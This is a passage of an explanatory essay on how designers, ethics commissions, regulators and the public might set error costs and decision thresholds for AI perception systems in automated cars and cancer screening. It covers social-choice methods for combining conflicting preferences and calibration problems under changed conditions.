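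Suppose a fleet's cameras encounter a million unclear shapes a year, each with a calibrated 5% probability of being a person. With a threshold of 9%, the cars report none and miss about 50,000 people. With a threshold of 1%, they report all of them and raise about 950,000 false alarms. The designer can predict these totals closely but can't identify anyone the errors will affect, and most of the errors will hurt nobody.

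Chan and colleagues consider two common objections to using trolley problems in debates about automated cars, one of which is that such dilemmas almost never happen. This objection doesn't apply to error costs, because a network can't report anything without a decision rule. The choice of costs could still be ignored if every reasonable cost matrix had the same effect, but the German survey's costs changed how many people the network overlooked.

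The other objection is that trolley problems leave out morally important features of real cases, such as uncertainty and the manufacturer's duties to its passengers. Chan and colleagues accept that this is also partly true of their survey, since its participants couldn't see what their ratings would lead to.

### Choosing the matrix and judging the victims

To deal with this, Chan and colleagues separate two moral assessments. Stage 1 assesses the choice of a matrix, which the designer makes knowing only the probabilities of its consequences. Stage 2 assesses what that choice leads to in particular cases, including who gets hurt. Consequentialists, who judge choices by their results, need stage 2 to assess stage 1. People who think some rules hold whatever the results can assess the two separately. Because stage 2 comes after the choice, it can only lead to a revision of the matrix.

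The two assessments can conflict. Suppose that a new matrix cuts the number of pedestrians hurt each year from ten to six. Seven of the original ten now escape injury, but three people who would have been safe under the old matrix are hurt. Comparing the matrices overall, the new one is clearly better. Case by case, adopting it seems to sacrifice three people to save seven, which is what troubles many people about pulling the lever in the trolley problem. A designer who ruled out every such change could hardly ever improve a vision system, because almost any update creates a few new errors. Ethics commissions have therefore had to say when a general reduction in harm is acceptable.

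### The German commission's rules

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had 14 members, led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, and produced 20 rules. In August 2017, the transport ministry promised to implement and enforce them, according to Engadget's *Germany will implement ethical guidelines for self-driving tech* (2017). The rules don't mention error costs, but several have consequences for a cost matrix.

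| Rule | What the commission requires | Consequence for error costs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Prevent accidents where practically possible, with minimal risk to vulnerable road users | Missing a person should cost more than a false alarm |
| 7 | In unavoidable danger, accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to people | Mistaking a person for an object should cost more than the reverse |
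| 9 | Do not distinguish people by personal features or offset victims against one another | Missing one person should cost the same as missing another |
| 9 | General programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | A matrix chosen in advance may be acceptable |

Equal error costs are hard to reconcile with rule 7, because they make mistaking a person for a pole no worse than mistaking a pole for a person. But the rules don't specify how much worse the first mistake should be. Rule 5 requires as little risk as possible, and designers who followed it literally would set the threshold at zero and make the car unusable. Chan and colleagues point out that designers have to balance this risk against other values.

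The commission also gives human life unconditional priority over property. This rule would require an unlimited cost ratio if false alarms damaged only property, but a needless emergency stop can also injure a passenger or the driver behind. The commission recognised a similar problem with the rule, since damage to a road tanker or a power grid can end up harming people. It kept the rule because the rule was technically feasible and seemed likely to prevent the most accidents.

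The commission would also protect highly developed animals before ordinary property. A network trained on the 19 Cityscapes classes can't make this distinction, because none of them is for animals.

Rule 9 comes closest to the two-stage problem. The commission defends general programming by comparing it with vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. The argument depends on the condition that the programming "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure". Chan and colleagues quote this condition but conclude that a matrix complies if it reduces injuries overall, which is a weaker test.

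The costs from their own survey may fail the stricter test. Compared with the highest-probability rule, the passengers' costs make the network more likely to recognise someone on the pavement but less likely to recognise someone standing in the road. The second change may do no harm, because the network then reports the doubtful cases as vehicles, which the car would also avoid. But the total number of people overlooked can't show whether anyone is worse off.

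Taken strictly, the commission's condition would rule out almost any change to a vision system, since no change helps everyone equally. A more workable version would require that no group's risk rises. Engineers could begin to check this by counting the people the old rule detected but the new one misses. Chan and colleagues report only the totals for each rule.

The commission's members could not agree on whether a car may take the course that kills the fewest people when several are already in danger, so they left the question open.

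### The European recommendations and the people exposed

An expert group appointed by the European Commission gave more weight to the road users who face the greatest risk. Its report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), recommends comparing each group's share of harm with its share of time on the road. If cyclists accounted for 5% of that time but 15% of deaths, regulators might require cars to slow down near them or give them more space. The expert group would allow this only if cars can detect cyclists reliably and the total harm to other road users does not rise above its present level.

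A cost matrix could reflect this recommendation by penalising a missed cyclist more heavily. The German survey could not, because it grouped riders with pedestrians and bicycles with lorries. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that merging classes this way is itself a moral choice.

The two commissions don't fully agree. The German condition calls for equal reductions in risk, while the European group would allow larger reductions for people who are now worst off. The European examples include extra caution around children and wheelchair users, but German rule 9 prohibits distinctions by age or physical constitution in unavoidable accidents. A car could satisfy both by taking extra care around these groups in ordinary driving and making no distinctions in an emergency. A single fixed matrix can't do that, because it assigns the same costs in both situations. The designer could make the costs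 depend on the situation, or keep them equal and have the planning software leave more room around children and wheelchair users once the network has detected them.

People exposed to a risk have a strong claim to decide how heavily each kind of error should count, since they may die if the system misses them. The main objection is that false alarms do them little harm. A pedestrian who never rides in an automated car has no reason to resist a threshold of 0.1%, however often the car stops as a result. The group is also hard to define. Someone may be a passenger in the morning and a pedestrian at lunchtime, and a driver following the car is at risk from its false alarms.

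For unavoidable crashes, Bonnefon and colleagues decline to prescribe who should be hit. They would accept a car's behaviour if it had distributed risk fairly throughout the events leading to the crash and no reasonable earlier action could have prevented the dilemma. That suits error costs, which distribute risk long before any crash. (Bonnefon was also one of the Moral Machine researchers, so this restraint didn't come from ignorance of the public's answers.)

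The group also wants the public to deliberate on how cars should distribute risk. It defines public deliberation broadly, as any process that involves people outside political and regulatory bodies in discussions or decisions. The German slider survey might barely qualify, but its participants never discussed their answers or saw what effect their ratings would have. A citizens' panel that could question engineers and revise its ratings would come much closer to what the group describes.

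### What passengers can consent to

The philosopher Jason Millar has argued for leaving some of these decisions to the user. In his tunnel problem, a driverless car is approaching a narrow tunnel when a child falls in the road. The car can hit the child, or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014) notes that people had debated what a car should do in such cases but had paid little attention to who should decide. Millar compares engineers to doctors, who must obtain a patient's informed consent and may not make deeply personal choices on the patient's behalf. He argues that engineers should not make such choices for a car's user either.

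In the poll reported in Robohub's *If a death by an autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?*, readers were divided over the tunnel problem but often confident. About 48% called the question easy, including 47% of those who would drive on and about 51% of those who would swerve. This supports Millar's point that an engineer can't assume the user would agree with the engineer's choice.

The analogy fails because the child has not consented. A patient who refuses an operation mainly risks their own life, whereas the passenger would be deciding about someone else's. *The Tunnel Problem*, a post on a University of Oxford ethics blog, suggests a closer medical comparison in which two patients need the same organ and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it.

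Weighting errors by harm raises the same difficulty in every image. Suppose hitting a pedestrian causes 1,000 units of harm, 20 of them to the passenger, and a needless stop causes 1 unit, all to the passenger. If everyone's harm counts, the ratio of harms is 1,000 and the threshold for stopping is 0.1%. A passenger who considered only their own harm would have a ratio of 20 and a threshold of 4.8%. Real passengers may be less selfish, and those in the German survey rated mistaking a person for road as the worst error. Even so, they can't consent to a risk on someone else's behalf. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving takes a similar view in rule 9, which says that people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who are not involved. The Commission also doesn't require passengers to sacrifice themselves.

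Chan and colleagues cite the European group's recommendation on user choice alongside Millar's argument. That recommendation, from the chapter on data, is about consent to the use of personal information, so it doesn't give passengers authority over crash risk.

Consent works better in cancer screening. A woman bears most of the harm from a missed cancer or a false alarm, and a clinic could apply her preferred threshold to her own mammogram without changing anyone else's. Her choice would still affect other patients if the extra false alarms took up appointments they needed. A car's owner could have a narrower choice, such as a setting that made the car more cautious around pedestrians than the law required but never less. Even this would expose the drivers behind it to more unnecessary braking.

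### Experts and manufacturers

Experts can predict the consequences of an error far better than most survey participants can. A radiologist knows how quickly a missed tumour is likely to grow, and a safety engineer knows when a car can no longer stop in time. But this knowledge doesn't tell them how to weigh one harm against another, such as how many needless biopsies one earlier diagnosis is worth. The US health professionals who chose between AI systems for reading mammograms fell into groups with clearly different priorities, so leaving the decision to experts would also mean deciding which experts to follow.

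Manufacturers know their systems best. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from the car industry, stress that safety depends on the whole vehicle, since the planning software may correct a perception error before it does harm. A matrix imposed from outside could be wrong for a particular car, or become wrong after an update. Manufacturers are also accountable for the results. The German commission's rule 10 shifts accountability from the motorist to those who make and operate the system, and to the bodies responsible for infrastructure, policy and legal decisions.

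Manufacturers have a conflict of interest in deciding whose preferences count. Smooth journeys sell cars, while the harm from a missed pedestrian falls mainly on someone who isn't a customer. Liability for accidents reduces this conflict but may not remove it, particularly if victims can't find out how the car weighted different errors. *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a Technical University of Munich article about the commission member Christoph Lütge, is headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

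The commission's reasons for that view apply to more than programmers. It objects that when someone else makes a life-or-death decision in advance, even correctly, the individual loses that choice, and it also warns against the state prescribing such choices. Error costs must be in place before the car sets off, so a complete ban on outside decisions would leave nobody to set them. The commission's acceptance of general programming is more practical and leaves room for a public authority to set limits.

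### Who sets acceptable risk in law

Regulators have the best claim to authority, because they act under laws passed by elected governments and can bind every manufacturer. But existing law does little to specify how heavily each kind of error should count. It generally sets a broad safety standard and leaves manufacturers to show that their systems meet it.

Germany has gone furthest in turning ethical rules into law. Its 2021 act on autonomous driving requires a car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority and forbids it to weigh lives by personal characteristics. These requirements closely follow the commission's rules 7 and 9, and neither set contains a cost ratio.

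The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risks until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The provider makes that judgement first, and authorities can examine the process behind it. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to road vehicles, which have separate approval rules. Under the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, a manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable safety risk, and the rules include an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drove ten hours a day could cause about 36 deaths a year and stay within that limit. The limit doesn't determine how to weigh missed hazards against needless braking, because two systems could both meet it even if one braked needlessly ten times as often.

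In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a minister to prepare a statement of safety principles after consulting representatives of industry, road users and road-safety groups. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall. The Act gives the people affected a clearer role in setting the standard than the other laws do. But careful drivers don't state how much worse one error is than another, so engineers will still have to infer this from how such drivers behave, for example how much they slow down for a shape that might be a child.

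Technical standards refer to society's values without explaining how to find them. Chan and colleagues quote the car industry's definition of unreasonable risk as risk that is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, was still in preparation when they wrote and came out in December 2024. It explains how to set safety requirements for AI and gather evidence that a system meets them, but doesn't supply a cost matrix. A survey of how harmful people judge different errors to be could provide some of the missing evidence about society's values, but it would measure opinion and have all the weaknesses that the Moral Machine's critics described.

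US federal law relies more on correcting problems after they occur. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and the regulator can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. In Waymo's construction-zone recall, for example, the possible fault in how the software ranked hazards became apparent only after cars had driven into closed lanes.

In practice, manufacturers set most error costs, and regulators judge the results. A regulator could do more without setting the whole cost matrix. It could ask the people who would bear the harm to value the outcomes, then use their answers to set a minimum cost ratio for missing a person. The manufacturer would choose its costs within that limit and publish them. Publication would fit the German commission's rule 12, which calls for programming guidance that is public and open to independent review. The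 regulator would still need a defensible way to combine hundreds of conflicting answers into a single minimum.

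## Combining answers that disagree

Suppose a regulator consults two people. One considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and the other considers them equally bad. Individually, they would choose thresholds of 1% and 50%. A designer who needs one threshold for both could average their harm ratings, but must first choose which error has a rating of 1.

| | False alarm set to 1 | Miss set to 1 |
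|---|---|---|
| First person | miss 100 | false alarm 0.01 |
| Second person | miss 1 | false alarm 1 |
| Ordinary average | miss 50.5 | false alarm 0.505 |
| Threshold from the average | 2% | 34% |
| Geometric mean | miss 10 | false alarm 0.1 |
| Threshold from the geometric mean | 9% | 9% |

Averaging the same answers can give a threshold of 2% or 34%. The geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, gives 9% either way.

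### Why the unit matters

Each person's answer is a ratio, so it fixes their costs only up to scale. Doubling both of one person's costs doesn't change the decisions that person wants, but it doubles their influence on the average. The designer therefore has to choose a scale for each person, which means assuming a comparison between people that neither of them made. Suppose the first person's ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost is 100 times the second's. If the designer sets the cost of a false alarm to 1 for both, they assume that the two people mind false alarms equally and that the first minds a miss 100 times as much as the second. If they set the cost of a miss to 1 for both, they assume that the two mind misses equally and that the first minds false alarms a hundredth as much as the second.

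The threshold from an ordinary average is

group threshold = Σ_i w_i t_i / Σ_i w_i

where t_i is person i's own threshold and w_i is the sum of that person's two costs. With false alarms set to 1, the weights are 101 and 2, so the first person almost gets their way. With misses set to 1, the weights are 1.01 and 2. By choosing the weights, a designer can produce any threshold between 1% and 50%. Averaging the two thresholds directly may look neutral, but it gives 25% and amounts to making each person's costs add up to 1.

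Rescaling one person's harm estimates multiplies both geometric means by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Chan and colleagues in effect used the geometric mean when they averaged slider positions. Their unit was the harm of mistaking a car for a bus, and participants may have disagreed about how bad that is. The effect of this disagreement cancels out fully only if each participant rated every class of object equally often, and otherwise cancels out partly.

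### What the theorems assume

Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison. The usual argument for adding people's judgements of harm together is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem with two assumptions, that the group's choices under uncertainty follow expected utility theory and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Such a group must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Neither the theorem nor the two people's answers determine the weights.

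Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, trace the missing weights to the choice of a common unit, which must be something everyone wants more of, such as one fewer false alarm. They show that three well-known rules differ only in their unit: Harsanyi's weighted sum, the Nash product (which multiplies people's gains) and relative utilitarianism (which gives everyone the same distance between their best and worst outcomes). Setting a miss to 1 is an example of relative utilitarianism, because neither person considers any outcome worse than a miss. Money is not a neutral unit either, since in one of their examples, adding up households' gains in money reverses the choice between two tax reforms.

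Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 uses less information, namely how each person ranks the options, with nothing about how strongly they feel. It requires a rule that

- produces a consistent ranking of three or more options, whatever rankings people hold;
- puts one option above another if everyone does;
- ranks any two options using only people's views of those two.

Arrow proved that the only rule that meets all the conditions is to let one person decide everything. In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) think comparing people's well-being is the most promising way to avoid this result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, others deny that a rule must meet all the conditions.

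Designers can easily break the last condition by accident. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which dividing each person's costs by their range lets a change to one option alter the ranking of two others. The same can happen with the two people above. Suppose the regulator adds a third kind of error to the survey, which the first person rates as bad as a miss and the second rates 50 times as bad. If the designer again sets each person's worst error to 1, the threshold falls from 34% to 3%, although neither person has changed their mind about misses or false alarms.

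*Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) summarises which rules remain possible when a designer keeps Arrow's last two conditions but can compare people to some extent.

| What the designer can compare between people | Rule that follows |
|---|---|
| Who is worse off, but not by how much | Minimise the cost to the worst-off person |
| Changes in cost, but not overall levels | Minimise a weighted sum of costs |
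| Both levels and changes | Combine the average cost with a term for inequality |
| Nothing | No rule, unless the designer fixes a benchmark |

(In the last case, letting one person decide would still technically be possible.) If a survey collects only cost ratios, the bottom row applies. With a benchmark, the rule becomes a Nash product of each person's reduction in cost relative to that benchmark. The result then depends on the benchmark but no longer on the unit.

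Suppose a calibrated network examines 10,000 unclear shapes and gives each a probability of being a person, with the probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If it reports a person whenever the probability exceeds a threshold t, it produces 5,000t² misses and 5,000(1 − t)² false alarms. Applied to the answers of the two people above, the Nash product gives a threshold of 39% if the benchmark is a detector that never reports a person, and 1.3% if the benchmark is a detector that always reports one.

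The geometric mean has a different fault, which can appear when there are more than two classes. Suppose an object in the road is equally likely to be a dog or a loose tyre, and the system can report either "clear road" or "unsure, slow down". One person assigns a cost of 100 to overlooking the dog and 4 to overlooking the tyre. The other reverses these costs. Both assign a cost of 30 to slowing down. Reporting a clear road has an expected cost of 52 for each of them, so both would rather slow down. But the geometric mean of 100 and 4 is 20, so under the combined matrix, reporting a clear road has a lower expected cost than slowing down, and the system doesn't slow down. This can't happen with a single cost ratio, because the group's threshold always lies between its members' thresholds.

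### A strong minority, and people who refuse to trade

Suppose 90 people have a cost ratio of 10 and another 10 people have a ratio of 1,000. The right-hand column of the table shows the result if one of those 10 people instead refuses to accept any miss, however many false alarms accepting one would prevent.

| Rule | Threshold | Threshold with one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Average, false alarm set to 1 | 0.9% | 0% |
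| Average, miss set to 1 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Geometric mean | 5.9% | 0% |
| Median | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Separate settings | 9.1% and 0.1% | 9.1%, 0.1% and 0% |
| Smallest possible loss for the worst-off group | 1.0% | 0% |

Under three of these rules, one respondent in a hundred can veto the whole system by choosing a threshold of 0%, which makes it useless. That respondent gives false alarms no weight, so "one fewer false alarm" can't serve as the common unit because not everyone wants it. Setting the weight of a miss to 1 avoids the veto, because that respondent's weight for a false alarm is then recorded as zero. The median avoids it because it depends only on which side of the middle each person is on. It therefore also works for respondents in choice experiments whose answers give only a lower limit on their ratio.

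The median also has a democratic justification. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that if each person has a favourite point on a line and likes options less the further they are from it on either side, the median favourite beats every other option in a majority vote. Thresholds fit this description when people weigh errors linearly, so Arrow's problem does not arise for a single threshold, though it can return with a full cost matrix. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even though each voter is consistent. Taking the median of each matrix entry also makes the result depend on the unit again.

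Exaggeration is another reason to prefer the median. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) gives a two-person example of how someone can exploit a rule based on the raw size of the numbers people give. In the group of 100, if one member of the majority claimed a ratio of 1,000,000, the average with false alarms set to 1 would give a threshold of 0.01% instead of 0.9%, but the median would not change. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that voting separately on each decision gives nobody a reason to misreport their preferences. For a single threshold, a majority vote on every image produces the same reports as the median.

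The drawback is that the median doesn't reflect how strongly the minority feels. It stays at 9.1% whether the 10 people have a ratio of 11 or 1,000,000. By the minority's own valuation, their expected cost at that threshold is 9.1 times their expected cost at the threshold they prefer, assuming the evenly spread probabilities from before.

The rule in the last row of the table deals with this by measuring each group's loss as a percentage of its own lowest achievable cost, which cancels out the units. It then makes the largest loss as small as possible. With the same network, this gives a threshold of 1.0%, which raises both groups' costs by 8%. The rule ignores group size, so one person with an extreme view could move the threshold a long way if the designer treated them as a group. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a milder version, which maximises total welfare while limiting the harm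 to any one group. If no group could lose more than 50%, the threshold could rise to 2.3%. A percentage limit doesn't work for someone who refuses all trades, because their lowest achievable cost is zero. The designer would have to limit the number of extra misses instead.

Separate settings satisfy a minority if its members bear the consequences of their own setting, as they largely do in cancer screening. On the roads, people with different views share the same streets, so the most a designer could do is vary the threshold by region. This could reflect differences like those the Moral Machine found between countries, but some people in each region would still disagree with its threshold.

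The rule for combining answers should depend on what the answers describe. When people report harm they have experienced themselves, there is a good case for adding up the harms in a common unit and limiting the loss to any one group. Opinions about harm to strangers are closer to votes, so the median is a suitable way to combine them.

### Collecting answers from a group

Little of the work on metric elicitation covers groups. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) still defines it as finding the metric that reflects an individual's preferences. Hiranandani suggests that a group of ethicists or other decision-makers could answer in place of one person when choosing a measure of fairness. The group would then have to agree on an answer to each comparison. If its members voted on pairs of thresholds, the search would end near the median of their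 preferred thresholds.

Research on language models has gone further, because developers train these models on many people's choices between pairs of responses. The standard method fits one score to each response using the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same formula as the logit model in choice experiments. Halpern and colleagues explain that when people disagree, the fitted scores rank responses by how often each one beats a randomly chosen alternative, which is the ranking a Borda count would give. Developers who use this method are therefore applying a voting rule, even if they don't intend to.

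Pooled choices can also hide a disagreement completely. Suppose a survey asks whether people would accept ten extra false alarms to avoid one miss. If half have a ratio of 100 and half a ratio of 1, half will accept. If everyone has a ratio of exactly 10, they will all be indifferent, and about half will accept too. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each person can be enough to tell such groups apart, under some assumptions about people's preferences. The screening surveys asked each person many more questions, but the analyst has to keep each person's answers together to make this distinction.

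### Whether the disagreement changes any errors

Before choosing a rule for combining answers, a team should check that it needs one. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) cites Arrow's theorem as a reason no single measure of prediction error can suit everyone, but adds that people's differing preferences may not substantially affect the analysis.

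Using each group's matrix with the same model on the same images, and comparing the errors, shows how much the groups' disagreement affects the results. Comparing only the matrices can mislead, because two that differ only in scale look different but produce identical reports. In the German survey, the group that rated missing a person as worse got the network that overlooked more people.

With two classes, two groups' thresholds lead to different reports only for images whose probability lies between the two thresholds. For cost ratios of 10 and 1,000, that means probabilities between 0.1% and 9.1%, or about 900 of the 10,000 shapes with evenly spread probabilities. If a better network put only 20 shapes in that range, the reports would differ for only those 20, even though each group kept the same cost ratio.

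The team should then use each group's own costs to value the errors from every setting. The results for the evenly spread shapes are below, with each group's lowest achievable cost set to 1.

| | Threshold 9.1% | Threshold 1.0% | Threshold 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the majority (ratio 10) | 1 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| Cost to the minority (ratio 1,000) | 9.1 | 1.08 | 1 |

The majority would lose at most 10% if it conceded completely, while the minority's loss would be nine times as high if it conceded. With a table like this, people may be able to settle a dispute that looks impossible to resolve when they argue about ratios.

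Finally, the team needs to know how much the errors would differ by chance. It can split one group's respondents into random halves, run each half's matrix through the model, and repeat this many times. A difference between two groups matters only if it is clearly larger than the usual difference between random halves. Chan and colleagues used shuffling to test whether their groups' matrices differed, but did not test the number of people overlooked in the same way. The gap of 73 people between the results for the passengers' matrix and the outside group's matrix could therefore partly reflect who happened to take the survey.

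## Applying the costs to a trained model's output

The least invasive way for a team to use a cost matrix is to leave the trained network unchanged and replace only the highest-probability rule with the cost-based rule, as the researchers did in the German slider survey. This needs no retraining, and the team can switch back at any time. Any change in the output must come from the matrix, so the method also shows clearly what effect a set of costs has.

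### An egoistic car and an altruistic car

In 2019 Chan and colleagues tried this with two cost matrices they had invented. The "altruistic" matrix assigns high costs to overlooking other road users, especially people. The "egoistic" matrix is based only on the safety and comfort of the car's passenger. Both assign costs of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 to confusions between six groups of classes. Every confusion within a group has a cost of 0.1, so the most probable class in the group is chosen. Wrongly reporting sky has a cost of 1,000, which in effect stops the network from reporting it.

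The researchers applied each matrix to the segmentation network DeepLabv3+'s output on the Cityscapes validation images. They then measured recall and precision in two parts of the image, one where road is usually the most common class and one where pavement is.

| Costs | Region | Recall, people | Precision, people | Recall, buildings | Precision, buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Street | 94.98% | 89.87% | 94.94% | 80.99% |
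| Altruistic | Street | 99.81% | 41.12% | 93.65% | 22.56% |
| Egoistic | Street | 70.07% | 93.88% | 99.93% | 15.15% |
| Equal | Pavement | 93.93% | 88.36% | 94.58% | 87.76% |
| Altruistic | Pavement | 99.86% | 39.42% | 95.22% | 24.94% |
| Egoistic | Pavement | 54.81% | 95.07% | 99.90% | 18.48% |

For every 10,000 pixels that show people in the street region, equal costs lead to about 500 missed pixels and 1,070 false positives. The altruistic costs reduce the misses to 19 but raise the false positives to about 14,300, or 27 more for each missed pixel recovered. Compared with equal costs, the egoistic costs add about 2,490 missed pixels and remove only 610 false positives, or four more misses for each false positive removed.

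A car using either set of costs would be unusable. With altruistic costs, most of what the network labels as people is something else. With egoistic costs, 85% of what it labels as building in the street region is something else, presumably because the matrix heavily penalises missing a building, since hitting a wall hurts the passenger. Chan and colleagues call the matrices *ad hoc* and recommend neither. The costs from their later survey changed the output of a similar network much less.

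The paper says that the egoistic matrix "almost completely refuses" to report people, which seems to conflict with a recall of 70% in the street. It bases this claim on a count of patches that the network missed entirely. Many of these patches are small, because the people the network mistakes for something else are mostly half hidden behind cars or corners. A large, close pedestrian contributes far more pixels to recall than a head above a car roof, so pixel recall can look tolerable even when the network misses many people.

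### Mixtures, and a rule that looks neutral

Chan and colleagues also mixed the matrices, using

C = α × equal + β × altruistic + γ × egoistic

where the three weights add up to one. Moving through the mixtures changes recall for people and buildings, which might suggest a simple dial between attitudes. But the position of the dial means little by itself. Multiplying one matrix by 100 doesn't change its own decisions, but it changes every mixture that includes it. Suppose the altruistic costs are 1,000 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. An even mixture with equal costs of 1 has a cost ratio of about 500 and a threshold of 0.2%. If the equal costs are 100 instead, the even mixture has a ratio of 11 and a threshold of 8.4%. This is the same problem of units that affects averaging people's answers.

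Another way to find more people is the maximum-likelihood rule, which picks the class for which the image's features are most typical, whatever the class's frequency. By Bayes' theorem, that means choosing the class k with the largest

p(k|x) / p(k)

where p(k) is how common the class is in the training data. It sounds like a purely statistical choice. But *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation* (2019) points out that the rule is optimal for one particular cost matrix, in which the cost of missing a class is inversely proportional to its frequency. If road fills 40% of pixels and people fill 1%, missing a person costs 40 times as much as missing road, and the threshold between the two is 2.4%.

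*Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation* (2019) uses the rule to search for overlooked objects. The rule suits this task well because the rare classes in street scenes include people and traffic signs. Chan and colleagues report that it greatly reduces the number of overlooked objects in rare classes but produces many more false detections. However, the rule is an arbitrary measure of harm. If fences filled half as many pixels as people, missing a fence would count twice as much as missing a person. Adding photographs of crowded streets to the training data would make each missed pedestrian count for less.

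### When the probabilities are wrong

A new decision rule can't correct badly calibrated probabilities. With a cost ratio of 10 and so a threshold of 9.1%, a network that gives 5% to a shape with a true 10% chance of being a person stays silent when it should report one. Measured in false alarms, the expected loss from wrongly staying silent is

loss = p × (cost ratio + 1) − 1

where p is the true probability. At 10% the loss is only 0.1, because the right decision was a close call. If the true probability were 40%, the loss would be 3.4. The dangerous errors are therefore objects to which the network gives almost no chance although they are often there.

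Engineers can correct some of this after training. The most common method is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number, T, before turning them into probabilities. Engineers choose T to fit a set of labelled images that the network has not trained on. A T above 1 makes the network less confident. In the example with two classes, a T of 1.34 would raise the 5% to 10%. The set of images can be small. In tests by Kirscher and colleagues, results changed little once it had at least 25 images.

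Temperature scaling keeps the classes in the same order of probability, so it never changes which class the highest-probability rule reports. Kirscher and colleagues favour methods with this property because more flexible ones can damage the segmentation. On badly degraded street images, one such flexible method changed the reported class of 11% of pixels and lowered the Dice score from 68.2% to 57.7%. But under a cost-based rule, temperature scaling can also change the reported class. For example, raising a person's probability from 5% to 10% leaves road as the most probable class but crosses the threshold for reporting a person, so a team that recalibrates a network has to test its cost-based output again.

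The harder problem is that calibration gets worse in unfamiliar conditions. Researchers usually measure it by expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident the network is and how often it is right. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DA-Cal*, report errors of 0.06 to 0.09 for networks trained and tested on Cityscapes, whose photographs show clear weather. For networks trained on the same photographs but tested in fog, rain, snow and darkness, the errors were 0.26 to 0.44. Kirscher and colleagues degraded the Cityscapes images artificially with noise, blur, glare, compression or haze, and found an error of 0.070 for mild damage and 0.153 for strong damage. (The two papers average over pixels differently, so their figures aren't comparable with each other.)

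Inaccurate probabilities change the costs that a car in effect applies. If a stated probability of 9.1% in fog corresponds to a real 25%, a system set up for a cost ratio of 10 behaves as though the ratio were 3, and so gives pedestrians less weight in fog even though nobody decided that it should.

Recalibrating on clear-weather images helps only a little. When Li and colleagues tried it on networks already adapted to bad weather with unlabelled photographs, it removed 12–17% of the calibration error. Their own method, which also learns from unlabelled bad-weather images, removed 42–47%. In Kirscher and colleagues' tests, averaging the probabilities of five networks lowered the error on strongly damaged images from 0.153 to 0.087, and adding temperature scaling lowered it to 0.062.

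Studies of image classifiers, which label a whole picture at once, suggest that the direction of the error can't be assumed either. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that older models were overconfident on familiar web images, while several newer ones were underconfident. An underconfident network tends to give too much probability to unlikely classes, so under a cost-based rule it raises too many false alarms. Temperature scaling corrected the newer models well on familiar images, but on the most distorted images it left one of them worse calibrated than before. The pattern did not hold for medical images, where calibration again worsened along with accuracy.

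Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms and chest X-rays, and tested them under real changes in conditions, such as a different scanner or hospital. Models built on large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and combining several models also improved calibration. Better calibration in unfamiliar conditions often came with worse calibration in familiar ones, so a team may also have to judge in which conditions poor calibration would do more harm.

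Most of these measurements cover only the most probable class, so a team using a cost-based rule should also check the small probabilities. For example, for each kind of weather, the team could collect the pixels to which the network gives a 5–15% chance of being a person and count how many are.

### Reading a cost ratio back from a threshold

Many systems have a threshold but no stated costs. The costs can be worked out from the errors the threshold allows. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) provide unusually complete figures for this in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. They ran an AI model called Mirai on 114,229 past mammograms from one US centre, 864 of them from women who received a cancer diagnosis within a year. They then simulated letting the AI clear every mammogram with a risk score at or below a threshold, without a radiologist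 reading it.

At a threshold of 0.05, the AI clears 41,127 mammograms, 49 of them from women with cancer. At 0.20, it clears 85,220, including 223 from women with cancer. Raising the threshold avoids 44,093 readings but misses 174 more cancers, which is about 253 readings avoided for each additional missed cancer. A clinic that prefers 0.20 to 0.05 is treating a missed cancer as no worse than 253 readings, while the opposite preference implies that it is at least that bad.

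The exchange rate gets worse as the threshold rises, so smaller steps narrow the range.

| Threshold raised | Readings spared | Extra cancers missed | Readings per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.05 | 29,840 | 46 | 649 |
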